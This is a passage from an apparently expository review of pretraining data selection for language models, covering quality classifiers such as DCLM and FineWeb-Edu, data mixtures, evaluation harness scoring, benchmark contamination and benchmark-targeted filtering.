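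Li and colleagues found that their model still improved with instruction tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow requests. They checked because this kind of filter might only give a model some of that training early, in which case the gain would vanish once everyone's models had been through that stage. After training on the same instruction data, their model scored 13.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of responses to user requests, compared with 15.4 for Mistral-7B.

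### Does the classifier find good pages or remove bad ones?

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that the usual explanation of classifier filtering is wrong. According to that explanation, developers would like to train on the positive examples but have too few, so they look for similar text on the web.

Their argument starts from what an ideal classifier would compute. If it sees equal numbers of positive examples and ordinary pages, its score for a page x is

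s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a page among the positive examples and on the web. Suppose that page A is very typical of the positive examples but also common on the web, so that it is only twice as likely in the first as in the second. It scores 2/3, or 0.67. Page B is much rarer among the positive examples, but ten times as likely there as on the web, and it scores 10/11, or 0.91. The filter keeps B first, although A is more typical of the positive examples. In effect, the classifier rewards pages for being unlike the ordinary web.

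Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with 350-million-parameter models, using a classifier on embeddings instead of fastText. Accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Easy generally rose as they tightened the filter. When the classifier's positive examples were mathematical web pages, however, the strictest filtering lowered accuracy, probably because the selected text was too specialized. If the filter worked by imitation, the models should have become better at predicting the positive examples. With most sets of positive examples, they improved only up to a point, and some models trained on strictly filtered text predicted the positive examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

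The researchers then divided one set of positive examples into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved the models' predictions on the tenth least like ordinary web text, but made them much worse on the tenth most like it. So the classifier had in effect filtered the positive examples as well as the web text.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. They used OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers, to select the top 20% of the web pool, which gave them a set of positive examples large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1%. They then used the same set as the positive examples for a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% that this classifier chose reached 53.8%. They take this to show that filtered text can beat the positive examples themselves. But the second dataset was also far more selective, and their other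 results show that stricter selection usually helps, so stricter selection alone could explain the improvement.

DCLM's results also only partly fit the idea that the classifier works mainly by removing bad text. Spam and keyword lists look nothing like Wikipedia, so a classifier trained on Wikipedia should remove them about as well as one trained on ELI5, yet the Wikipedia classifier did worse than no classifier. A plausible explanation is that it also removed a lot of useful text, such as advice, conversation and instructions, which is no more like an encyclopedia than spam is. If so, the positive examples matter because they determine which ordinary pages the classifier removes along with the junk.

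### Human judges preferred a different filter

Li and colleagues also tested whether people can recognize good training text. Sixteen English-speaking graduate students and professors in AI rated 499 random documents that had passed the heuristic rules and deduplication. They scored each document 0 or 1 for its usefulness in training a language model, after seeing the list of benchmarks that would be used to evaluate the models. The instructions told them to consider whether the document would help with open-ended requests such as writing a letter, and whether it contained harmful content. Examples of good documents included a noodle recipe and a clumsily written article about travel guides, and an example of a bad one was a page of dial-in details for a prayer line.

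Three experts who had read the same instructions voted on each document. On average, two judges agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins, and all three agreed on 281 documents.

The researchers then used ROC-AUC to compare each filter's scores with the majority votes. ROC-AUC is the chance that a filter ranks a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 50%. AskLLM came closest to the human judges at about 82%, but the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on CORE, while models trained on the selections of several fastText filters scored more than 31. The best and worst fastText filters agreed with the judges nearly equally, at about 73%, so agreement did not help to tell them apart.

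Most individual tests showed no visible relationship either. Filters that agreed more with people seemed to do slightly better on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, and slightly worse on SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage given to the model.

Part of the mismatch may come from the measure. ROC-AUC measures how well a filter ranks all the documents, but training uses only the top 15% or so, which is about 75 of the 499. A filter could rank the middle of the list as people would and still choose the wrong pages at the top. Li and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that people may choose text that is too uniform. A judge sees one document at a time and can't tell whether the collection already has many others like it.

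Asking people to rate documents is evidently a poor way to choose between two filters that both work. But the study doesn't show that human judgment is useless, since AskLLM still beat no filter by 1.1 points in the main comparison.

### FineWeb-Edu: a language model as the judge

Hugging Face selected pages for FineWeb-Edu using a written description of what it wanted instead of a collection of good examples. Penedo and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model, to grade 460,000 random pages from FineWeb for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. The model added up points for separate criteria, which worked better than asking for a single rating. They instructed it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

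Grading all of FineWeb this way would have taken far too much compute, so the team trained a small model to predict the grades. They added a linear layer to an existing embedding model and trained only that layer, using 410,000 of the graded pages. On the other 50,000, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% at separating pages graded 3 or higher from the rest. (F1 combines the share of selected pages that qualify with the share of qualifying pages that the classifier selects.) Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 hours, less than one 7B-2x training run.

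Keeping pages with a grade of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that the looser version, with a minimum grade of 2, has 5.4 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues chose the stricter version because it gave the best balance between scores on knowledge and reasoning tests and scores on other tests such as HellaSwag. In their 1.7-billion-parameter models, the stricter version raised MMLU from 33% to 37% and ARC from 46% to 57%.

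The filter also greatly increased the share of pages on education, history and politics, and reduced the share on business, law, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code than one trained on plain FineWeb, but worse at predicting social media and ordinary web pages, including tweets in African American English.

Under DCLM's recipe, FineWeb-Edu scored much lower than DCLM-Baseline on CORE, MMLU and the full set of 53 tasks, where it scored 24.5 against 31.8 at 7B-2x. DCLM's text without any classifier scored 39.7 on CORE at 7B-1x, a point more than FineWeb-Edu under what appear to be the same settings. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the educational classifier, because the two corpora also differ in extraction, heuristic rules and deduplication.

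Hugging Face's own comparison came out nearly even. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each dataset, and on mixtures of the two:

| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM-Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
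| HellaSwag | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| Average | 51.6 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on the three tests of school and academic knowledge, while those trained on DCLM-Baseline scored higher on the three tests of everyday common sense. This matches how the data was chosen, since FineWeb-Edu's filter graded pages for educational value and DCLM-Baseline's favored chatty explanations. Only three of CORE's 22 tasks are school science tests, the kind FineWeb-Edu does well on, which probably explains some of DCLM-Baseline's lead under the DCLM recipe. The two groups also used different evaluation harnesses, which particularly affects the MMLU comparison.

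### What does a quality score measure?

In the Dolma paper, Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" partly because readers may take it to describe how informative or comprehensive a text is, or other things that people value. DCLM's human-judgment study supports this concern, since the filter that produced the best training text was not the one that agreed most with people about which documents were good.

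Mizrahi and colleagues argue that web pages can't be ranked on a single scale of quality, because a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article can only be ranked for a particular purpose. When they selected pages that resembled HellaSwag questions, the resulting model scored 61.5 on HellaSwag and 28.7 on MMLU. When they selected pages that resembled MMLU questions, it scored 50.8 on HellaSwag and 53.0 on MMLU. Equally good filters can also choose different pages. DCLM's classifier and a filter aimed at a varied set of 39 benchmarks agreed on only 32% of their top documents, yet the models trained on their selections performed almost identically.

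Nait Saada and colleagues proposed a stricter test of whether a score measures quality. If one dataset is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean one should predict even the dirty text better than a model trained for equally long on the dirty text. This can happen because real training is imperfect and clean text can be easier to learn from, though a perfect learner would never show the effect. They first made clearly dirty text by shuffling the tokens in some documents. Models trained on less shuffled mixtures generally predicted the more shuffled mixtures better than models trained on those mixtures did, as the test requires.

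Nait Saada and colleagues found no such pattern in datasets they had filtered with a classifier at different levels of strictness. They conclude that the classifier's scores are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject, and that developers should see this kind of filtering only as a way to make the training text more like the tests.

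## Does adding curated sources to web text help?

The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma combine web crawl data with text from other sources. The Dolma and DCLM experiments both tested this approach on models with a little over a billion parameters. In the Dolma experiments, models trained on mixed corpora did better than those trained on web text alone. In the DCLM experiments, adding other sources improved models trained on weakly filtered web text but made those trained on DCLM-Baseline slightly worse.

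### Mixed corpora predict varied text better

Soldaini and colleagues trained a model on each of six corpora, using the same setup as in their other ablations. C4, RefinedWeb and the English part of mC4 (a multilingual version of C4) contain only web text, while The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma mix web text with other sources. They measured each model's perplexity on Paloma, a test collection with hundreds of narrow kinds of text, such as Wall Street Journal articles, academic papers sorted by field and posts from the forum 4chan.

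A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. By this measure, the model trained on The Pile did well, and the one trained on Dolma nearly matched it, although Dolma has a much larger share of web text. The RedPajama model was somewhat behind, and the models trained on the three web-only corpora did clearly worse.

Paloma's averaging favours mixed corpora because it gives the domains within each source equal weight, however little text they contain. Suppose a web-only model has a perplexity of 10 on web pages and 30 on code, while a mixed-source model has 11 and 12. On a test made up of 95% web pages and 5% code, the web-only model does better, with an average perplexity of 10.6 against 11.0. If both kinds of text count equally, the mixed-source model does better, with 11.5 against 17.3. Equal weighting is reasonable for finding gaps in what a model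 can read, but it is a poor guide to performance on typical web text.

The Pile also had an advantage because Paloma includes held-out text from it. But Paloma includes held-out text from C4 and mC4 too, and the models trained on those corpora still did poorly.

Soldaini and colleagues also asked how much extra text a model needs, using four mixtures of Dolma's sources:

| Mixture | Web | Code | Papers and encyclopedias | Books |
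| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sources in their natural proportions | 83.5% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Reference material and books doubled | 81.2% | 13.5% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Similar to Gopher's mixture | 68.4% | 5.4% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

All four models predicted web pages about equally well, even though the mixtures replaced up to a third of the web text. The web-only model was worse at predicting code and academic papers. On papers, the mixture with 4.9% reference material did almost exactly as well as the one with 24.2%. A small amount of a specialized source therefore seems to give most of the benefit, at least for predicting that kind of text.

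### The better the web text, the less the extra sources help

Li and colleagues tested extra sources at the 1B-1x scale by replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv papers and GitHub code, in the proportions used for the first LLaMA model. The total number of training tokens stayed the same.

| Web text | CORE, web only | CORE, with extra sources | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
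| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's web portion | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

The gain shrinks steadily as the web text improves. A simple calculation reproduces the pattern quite well. Suppose that the score of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, and that the extra sources are worth 29 points:

score with extra sources = 0.67 × (web-only score) + 0.33 × 29

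This gives 25.4 for C4, 25.7 for RedPajama's web portion, 26.4 for RefinedWeb and 30.4 for DCLM-Baseline, all within about half a point of the measured scores. On this account, the extra sources were equally useful in all four experiments, raising the score when they replaced web text worth less than 29 points and lowering it when they replaced web text worth more. The 29 is a fitted number, so a model trained only on these sources would not necessarily score 29.

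The 1.2-point loss for DCLM-Baseline is weak evidence by itself, because CORE scores vary by about a point between repeated runs at this scale. The trend across the four corpora is more convincing.

The comparison may have been unfair to the extra sources, because a strict classifier had selected the web text in DCLM-Baseline while the books and code had gone through no such filter. Li and colleagues therefore ran the same fastText classifier on four of the sources, kept only the highest-scoring documents and added each source separately. CORE fell from 31.7 to 31.5 with arXiv papers, 31.0 with Wikipedia, 30.6 with books and 30.0 with GitHub code. The average over all 53 tasks also fell in all four cases.

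All four sources scored below the baseline, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all four comparisons use the same baseline run. That run scored 31.7, while DCLM-Baseline scored 31.1 in the earlier experiment. Measured against 31.1, Wikipedia makes almost no difference and arXiv papers help slightly. Books and code still lower the score, but only by 0.5 and 1.1 points. The safest reading is that adding these sources to well-filtered web text doesn't raise CORE, and that code probably lowers it.

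The classifier may also have been unreliable on these sources, because it learned to recognize instructions and plain-language answers, and good computer programs don't resemble either.

### Why both results can be true

The two projects ranked some of the same corpora differently. In DCLM's first comparison, RefinedWeb had a higher CORE score than RedPajama and Dolma, but on Paloma it had a worse perplexity than both. The models differed in size, but the more important difference is probably that Paloma measures how well a model predicts many kinds of text, while CORE mostly measures how well it answers questions.

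Filtering web text can raise a model's benchmark accuracy while worsening its perplexity. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained models at the 1B-1x scale on a random sample of cleaned web text and on the text that each of two quality filters selected. The random sample gave a perplexity of 12.1 on held-out text and an average accuracy of 51.6% on nine tests. DCLM's fastText filter raised accuracy to 55.1% but worsened perplexity to 14.0. FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised accuracy to 54.2% but worsened perplexity to 14.7, so a developer who chose data by perplexity alone would have rejected both filters.

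This is an expected result of strict filtering. A model trained only on the tenth of the web that one classifier rates highest sees little text like the other nine tenths, so it predicts that text worse. That doesn't lower its score on a test that doesn't cover such text.

The quality of the replaced web text matters too. None of the web-only corpora in the Dolma experiment had gone through a quality classifier, so the curated sources replaced fairly weak text. The DCLM results suggest that these sources would have helped those corpora on CORE as well. Only DCLM-Baseline was good enough that replacing some of its web text with curated sources hurt performance.

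Wikipedia and books can be worth adding to a lightly filtered crawl, but a developer who already has a strong filter should not expect them to raise scores on general question answering. A developer who wants a model that reads code or scientific papers well needs some of that text regardless of the filter.

### Code and mathematics are the main exception

Li and colleagues trained their final model on the 3.8 trillion tokens of web text in DCLM-Baseline, plus code from StarCoder and mathematical text from ProofPile2. These additions make up about 7% of the 4.1 trillion total. The team included them to make the model useful for mathematics and programming as well, which their main tests hardly covered.

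After two trillion tokens, DataComp-LM switched to a different mixture while lowering the learning rate, much as Ai2 had done with OLMo 1.7. The final mixture was 70% web text, chosen with a stricter cut-off, and 30% mathematical text. DataComp-LM ran this stage twice from the same starting point, for 200 billion and 270 billion tokens, then took a weighted average of the two models' parameters. The mathematical text therefore came to 60 billion tokens in one run and 81 billion in the other, a small part of the total training.

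MMLU rose from about 52 before this stage to 62.7 after the shorter run and 63.4 after the longer one. This gain can't all be credited to the mathematical text, because the learning rate fell and the filter became stricter at the same time. A falling learning rate usually improves scores whatever the data.

The averaged model still solved only 2.1% of the school word problems in GSM8K. After 80 billion tokens of instruction tuning, it solved 52.5%. There is no comparable result for a model pretrained without mathematics, so it's unclear how much the mathematics in pretraining contributed. But the increase shows that a model's score before tuning can be far below what it will reach afterward.

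Soldaini and colleagues ran a cleaner test for code. They trained three models on mixtures of C4 and GitHub code, with 0%, 5% and 15% code, and tested them on three kinds of task. The bAbI tasks are simple reasoning questions about short texts, and the WebNLG tasks involve turning structured facts into sentences. For GSM8K, the team first trained the models further on the benchmark's training set of math problems. In one version the models answered in words, and in the other they wrote a short Python program to compute the answer.

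| Task | No code | 5% code | 15% code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bAbI | 0.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| WebNLG | 16.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| GSM8K, answers in words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, answers as programs | 11.8 | 14.2 | 14.7 |

Raising the share of code from zero to 5% helped in three of the four rows. Raising it from 5% to 15% clearly helped only on WebNLG, since the other differences are smaller than the variation between random seeds. As with academic papers, most of the gain came from the first few percent.

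GSM8K shows why the benefit of code is easy to miss. All three models failed completely when they answered in words, and training on code helped only when they could write programs. Soldaini and colleagues point out more generally that researchers can't fully measure the effect of code until a model can write programs that run, which usually takes further training. DCLM's benchmark scores models before any such training, so its result for GitHub code covers only some of code's uses.

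### How WebOrganizer chooses a mixture

RedPajama and the DCLM experiment copied LLaMA's proportions, which came with no evidence that they were the best. Newer methods estimate good proportions from many small training runs. Wettig and colleagues, who include the two leaders of the Dolma project, built one such method, WebOrganizer. It divides the web text itself into categories and changes how much of each goes into the training data, without adding outside sources.

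The team first defined 24 topics, such as Health or Science & Technology, and 24 formats, such as Tutorial or Academic Writing. It refined the definitions by checking how Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large language model, sorted sample pages. Some categories are broader than their names suggest. For example, Tutorial includes cooking recipes, and Science & Technology includes mathematics.

Sorting a whole corpus with such a large model would take far too much compute, so the team trained two small classifiers of 140 million parameters each, one for topics and one for formats, to imitate its labels. They learned first from a million labels by a smaller Llama model, then from 80,000 labels by the large one. The classifiers sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens, made from DCLM's 1B-1x pool with heuristic filters and deduplication.

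To find out which categories help, the team then trained 512 models of 50 million parameters, each on one billion tokens with a different mixture of the 24 topics. It did the same for the formats. By the usual 6ND formula, one set of 512 models takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly two thirds of a single training run at 1B-1x.

Models this small can't answer MMLU questions, so the team measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answers on MMLU's training questions and HellaSwag's validation questions. The team then fitted a regression model to the 512 results to predict this measure for untested mixtures, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted result.

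The search could not raise any category above 6.5 times its natural share, which keeps the final model from having to repeat pages. The corpus has 200 billion tokens and the model trains on 29 billion, so a category can grow to about 6.9 times its natural share before its pages run out.

The last step was to combine the two mixtures. The 24 topics and 24 formats form 576 combinations, too many to test directly, so the team assumed that topic and format are independent and multiplied their shares. If the topic mixture is 20% science and the format mixture is 15% tutorials, then 3% of the training text should be science tutorials. The assumption is roughly right, because a page's topic is a weak predictor of its format. Where a combination had too few pages, the team used all of them and took more from the other combinations.

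The best mixture depended heavily on the target. For MMLU, the method greatly increased Science & Technology, followed by history and health, and favoured academic writing and question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, it favoured tutorials and pages on hobbies, homes and fashion. The models below, at the 1B-1x scale, used mixtures aimed at both tests:

| Selection | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests |
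| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Topic mixture | 31.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Format mixture | 31.7 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| Both mixtures | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter and both mixtures | 34.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| DCLM's fastText filter | 33.4 | 59.0 | 55.1 |
| DCLM's fastText filter and both mixtures | 33.8 | 63.1 | 56.1 |

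Choosing the right proportions of each category and then picking pages at random did about as well as FineWeb-Edu's filter. The combined method used the mixture to set how many tokens came from each category and the filter to select the best pages within it. This helped most where a filter was weak. FineWeb-Edu's filter alone had scored below a random sample on HellaSwag, and adding the mixtures raised its score by 6.5 points.

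The method also improved scores on tests it had not targeted. With both mixtures and no filter, the score on ARC's easier science questions rose by 7.5 points, more than on either target. But the predictions are noisy. The topic mixture lowered the score on HellaSwag, one of its two targets, and the one-point gain over DCLM's filter could be due to chance. Wettig and colleagues also say they don't know how well the mixtures would carry over to larger models.

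WebOrganizer also tested how much of a filter's gain comes from favouring certain categories. It measured the mix of categories each filter had produced, then drew random pages in the same proportions. This recovered 84% of the gain in average score for FineWeb-Edu's filter, but only 35% for DCLM's. So FineWeb-Edu's filter works largely by choosing subjects and formats, while DCLM's relies more on choosing among pages with the same subject and format.

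Ai2 chose the proportions for Dolma 3 in a similar way. Compared with the pool of cleaned text, the training mix has nearly five times the share of code, seven times the share of mathematical pages, and about the same share of Wikipedia and Wikibooks. This fits the earlier experiments, in which code and mathematics added abilities that web text didn't supply, while encyclopedias added little to well-filtered pages.

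### With images, mixing mattered more than filtering

Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about what matters most with *DataComp-VLM*, a newer benchmark in the DataComp family. They collected 160 datasets for training vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The datasets hold six trillion tokens of captioned images, documents that mix images and text, plain text, and instructions with answers. Participants can filter, mix, reformat or resample the datasets, then train models of one to eight billion parameters on 6.25 to 200 billion tokens.

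In the experiments, dataset quality depended mainly on how the data was mixed rather than on filtering. Mixtures with a lot of instruction data outperformed mixtures with a lot of captions, and their lead grew in larger runs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the team's best mixture scored 63.6% on a core set of 33 tasks, 5.4 points above one trained on FineVision, previously the best open dataset.

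DCLM found nearly the opposite for text, probably in large part because the starting material was different. DCLM-Pool is raw web text, full of spam and menus, so a filter has a lot to remove. The 160 datasets were already assembled for training by others, and they differ in kind more than random web pages do. That leaves less to filter out, and the proportions in which the datasets are mixed have more effect.

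The growing lead of instruction-heavy mixtures raises the question of whether small experiments can find the right proportions. Xie, Guo and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) report in *DecoupleMix* that small experiments can. They searched for the shares of broad abilities separately from the shares of the datasets within each one, and the best ratios from small models also worked at larger scales without further adjustment. This is compatible with the growing lead, since the best mixture can stay the same while its advantage grows.

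## How far do the rankings depend on the tests?

Every ranking in the DCLM experiments is based on test scores, so different tests, or a different way of marking the same test, could produce a different winner. Li and colleagues found DCLM-Baseline far ahead of FineWeb-Edu on MMLU, while Hugging Face found it slightly behind. Their models differed in size, but the two groups also marked the answers differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

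### Two ways to mark a multiple-choice answer

As in Dolma's tests, the harness counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, but that probability can be measured in two ways. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, and the options are A (oxygen), B (nitrogen), C (carbon dioxide) and D (helium).

In letter scoring, the prompt lists all four options and the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. A small model that hasn't learned how lettered options work might give A 0.31, B 0.24, C 0.26 and D 0.19, and nearly the same numbers for any other question. It would be right about a quarter of the time, even on subjects it had read about thousands of times, such as photosynthesis.

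In whole-answer scoring, the harness compares the probabilities of the answers, usually without showing the model the list. Suppose the model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.20, "carbon" 0.20, and "dioxide" after "carbon" 0.90. Then "carbon dioxide" has a probability of 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 and narrowly loses to "oxygen". Longer answers are at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one, so many harnesses correct for length. Here the geometric mean per token for "carbon dioxide" is the square root of 0.18, or about 0.42, and it wins.

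LLM Foundry, the evaluation harness used for DCLM's scores, compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters, while Hugging Face's LightEval compares the probabilities of the whole answers. Li and colleagues tested the same models with both on MMLU without worked examples. With letter scoring, all the 1B models scored around 25%, the level expected from guessing. With LightEval, they scored above chance, and their scores could be used to distinguish them.

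For strong models, however, LLM Foundry separated the scores better than LightEval. Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B all scored between 43% and 44% on MMLU in LightEval, but between 56% and 62% in LLM Foundry. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a score of 44% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and LightEval can hardly rank these three models. Li and colleagues suggest using LightEval for small models and a harness like LLM Foundry for larger ones, but they compared the two harnesses only on MMLU.

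The 7B-2x models trained on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline scored about the same on MMLU in LightEval, but the DCLM model led by nearly 10 points in LLM Foundry. One explanation is that the two models have similar knowledge but the DCLM model handles lettered options better. Its training text was selected by a classifier trained on instructions and on questions with answers, so it may include more text laid out like a quiz. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, much of DCLM-Baseline's lead on MMLU comes from a skill that a developer could also teach with a little tuning after pretraining.

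Letter scoring may also be why MMLU exaggerates the differences between corpora at this model size. At 7B-1x, the models trained on C4, RedPajama, Dolma, FineWeb-Edu and RefinedWeb scored between 25.1 and 26.5 on MMLU with five worked examples, while DCLM-Baseline's scored 38.3. On CORE, those five models scored between 37.1 and 39.7, and DCLM-Baseline's scored 44.1. At 1B-1x, DCLM-Baseline's model had the best CORE score of the six and the worst MMLU score, 23.8, which is within noise of random guessing.

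Even the number of worked examples in the prompt can change the gap between two models. In the tables of *Gaperon*, the paper's own 8B model beats Llama 2 7B on MMLU by 6.2 points with five examples and by 3.1 points with none.

Models can also answer some questions by a trick. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of biology knowledge related to weapons. They dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. For whole-answer scoring, they also dropped questions with options like "all of the above", which make no sense unless the model sees the full list.

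### Did test questions leak into the training text?

A web corpus can contain the test itself, because people post benchmark questions online. Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for pages that contained a question from MMLU or HellaSwag together with at least one of its answer options. For MMLU they looked only for the last sentence of each question, so that differences in formatting would hide fewer matches. They deleted the matching text and trained a new 7B-2x model on what was left:

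| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DCLM-Baseline | 51.8 | 77.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline with matches removed | 52.7 | 78.4 |

Both scores went up slightly, probably by chance, so leaked copies of this kind don't explain the results on these two tests.

The MMLU search flagged 0.007% of documents in DCLM-Baseline, compared with 0.009% in FineWeb-Edu and 0.001% in Dolma 1.7. DCLM-Baseline has 3.2 billion documents, so this comes to about 224,000 pages, or 16 for every MMLU question. A 7B-2x run reads about 7% of the dataset and would include roughly one flagged page per question. Many of the flagged pages were false alarms, since Li and colleagues deliberately set the search to catch too much.

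DataComp-LM also checked the other tests for overlap with the training data, this time without retraining. It called a question "dirty" if runs of at least ten tokens shared with the training data covered more than 80% of it. Leaving out the dirty questions hardly changed the model's scores. On BoolQ and SQuAD, which had many dirty questions, the model did slightly better on the rest. HellaSwag was an exception under a stricter rule that kept only questions with less than 20% overlap, but removing its matches from the training text before retraining hadn't lowered the score.

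A quality classifier can make leakage worse because leaked questions look like the text it is trained to find. *Gaperon* reports that DCLM's classifier ranks all the MMLU and GSM8K samples in the top 5% of documents. Keeping only the top 5% would preserve every leaked copy and make the copies about 20 times as common in the remaining data. DCLM's 10% cut-off would make them ten times as common.

*Gaperon* also measured the effect of leakage by deliberately mixing benchmark test questions into the ordinary text during the last stage of pretraining. The 8B model scored 64.9 on MMLU, compared with 52.0 for a version that had not seen the test sets. For the 24B model, the scores were 79.8 and 52.2. But the 8B model reached the average score of Qwen-2-7B only when test questions made up 16% of the final mix, which meant showing it the same questions many times. Even then, it did not answer every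 question correctly.

That share is more than 2,000 times the 0.007% of documents flagged in DCLM-Baseline, so accidental leakage probably added little to DCLM's scores. The comparison is rough because the *Gaperon* team added the questions late in training, and earlier contamination may lead to more complete memorization.

Contaminated training also raised scores on some tests that the team had left out of the training mix. The score on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions, rose from 39.4 to 56.3. Practice with the format of exam questions may explain much of this gain, and much of the MMLU gap between harnesses. The contaminated models wrote slightly worse stories, scoring about half a point lower on each of coherence, style and originality when another model graded them.

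### What string matching misses

All of these searches look for exact copies. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a compressed index that can find any string in DCLM-Baseline's 17 TB of text within seconds, and used it to check 24 benchmarks against several corpora. They cut each test entry into pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at every word, and calculated

η = (pieces found in the corpus) / (all pieces)

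An entry is clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. If a question has 20 pieces and the corpus contains 16 of them, η is 80% and the question is dirty.

Fifty characters is about eight or nine English words. If a copy of a test question has every seventh word changed, no fifty-character piece matches, so η is zero and the question counts as clean, although a model could learn the answer from that copy just as well. Mizrahi and colleagues didn't try to remove test questions from Nvidia's corpus Nemotron-CC, because a language model had rewritten part of its text and string matching can't recognize rewritten questions.

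People also often overestimate contamination. Xu and colleagues found it in 12 of the 24 benchmarks, reaching 40% for SQuAD. But for reading tests such as SQuAD, they searched for the passage rather than the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and a model trained on the article wasn't necessarily trained on the question. Their results are more worrying for ordinary question-and-answer tests, because most of the contaminated questions appeared with the correct answer.

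The check in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) is harder to dismiss because it covered both the training text and the tests. The paper searched DCLM data for runs of 13 words shared with benchmark questions. Removing the 161 affected questions, out of 36,934, changed the advantage of the paper's own filter over random selection only from 3.11 to 3.16 points for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. The advantage also remained when a smaller model was trained from scratch on text without the overlaps. Paraphrased questions could still have gone undetected, but they would explain the gain only if they were common in the filtered text and rare in the random sample.

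### Choosing text because it resembles the tests

Training data can suit a test without containing any of its questions. A developer who tries ten filters and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has indirectly chosen text for those benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* studies what happens when researchers do this openly. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), uses embeddings to rank web pages by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark questions. The paper also tried the same ranking with ELI5 and Wikipedia as the examples instead. For each question, BETR ranks a sample of ten million pages, and a page's score is its best rank across all the questions. To reach the top tenth, a page must be among the roughly 200 closest to at least one question.

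Mizrahi and colleagues used BETR to target ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC. They measured the benefit as a compute multiplier, where 2 means that a model trained on the selected text needs half the computation to reach the same score. They trained more than 500 models and fitted curves to the results. BETR's multiplier over DCLM's classifier was 1.8 when both selected from the same cleaned DCLM text, and 2.5 when both selected from Nemotron-CC. Its multiplier over no filtering was 4.7 on both datasets.

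The gain from filtering depended heavily on the test. On Nemotron-CC, BETR's multiplier over no filtering was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, 5.2 for MMLU and only 1.8 for WinoGrande. The same filter will therefore look much better on an average that includes many knowledge tests than on one made up mostly of language puzzles like WinoGrande's.

To find out what this targeting costs, Mizrahi and colleagues assembled 39 other tests from DCLM's suite of 53, leaving out any that overlapped with the ten. They also built a version of BETR aimed at these 39. The models in this comparison had seven billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

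| How the text was chosen | Average on the ten tests | Average on the 39 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 63.3 | – |
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |

The version aimed at the ten tests scored 1.7 points higher than DCLM's classifier on those tests and 2.1 points lower on the others. Anyone who looked only at the ten tests would have picked the wrong corpus for a general-purpose model. Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it.

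The 39 tests aren't neutral either, because they come from the suite that guided the choice of examples for DCLM's classifier. DCLM's score of 46.3 may therefore be inflated in the same way as BETR's 66.5.

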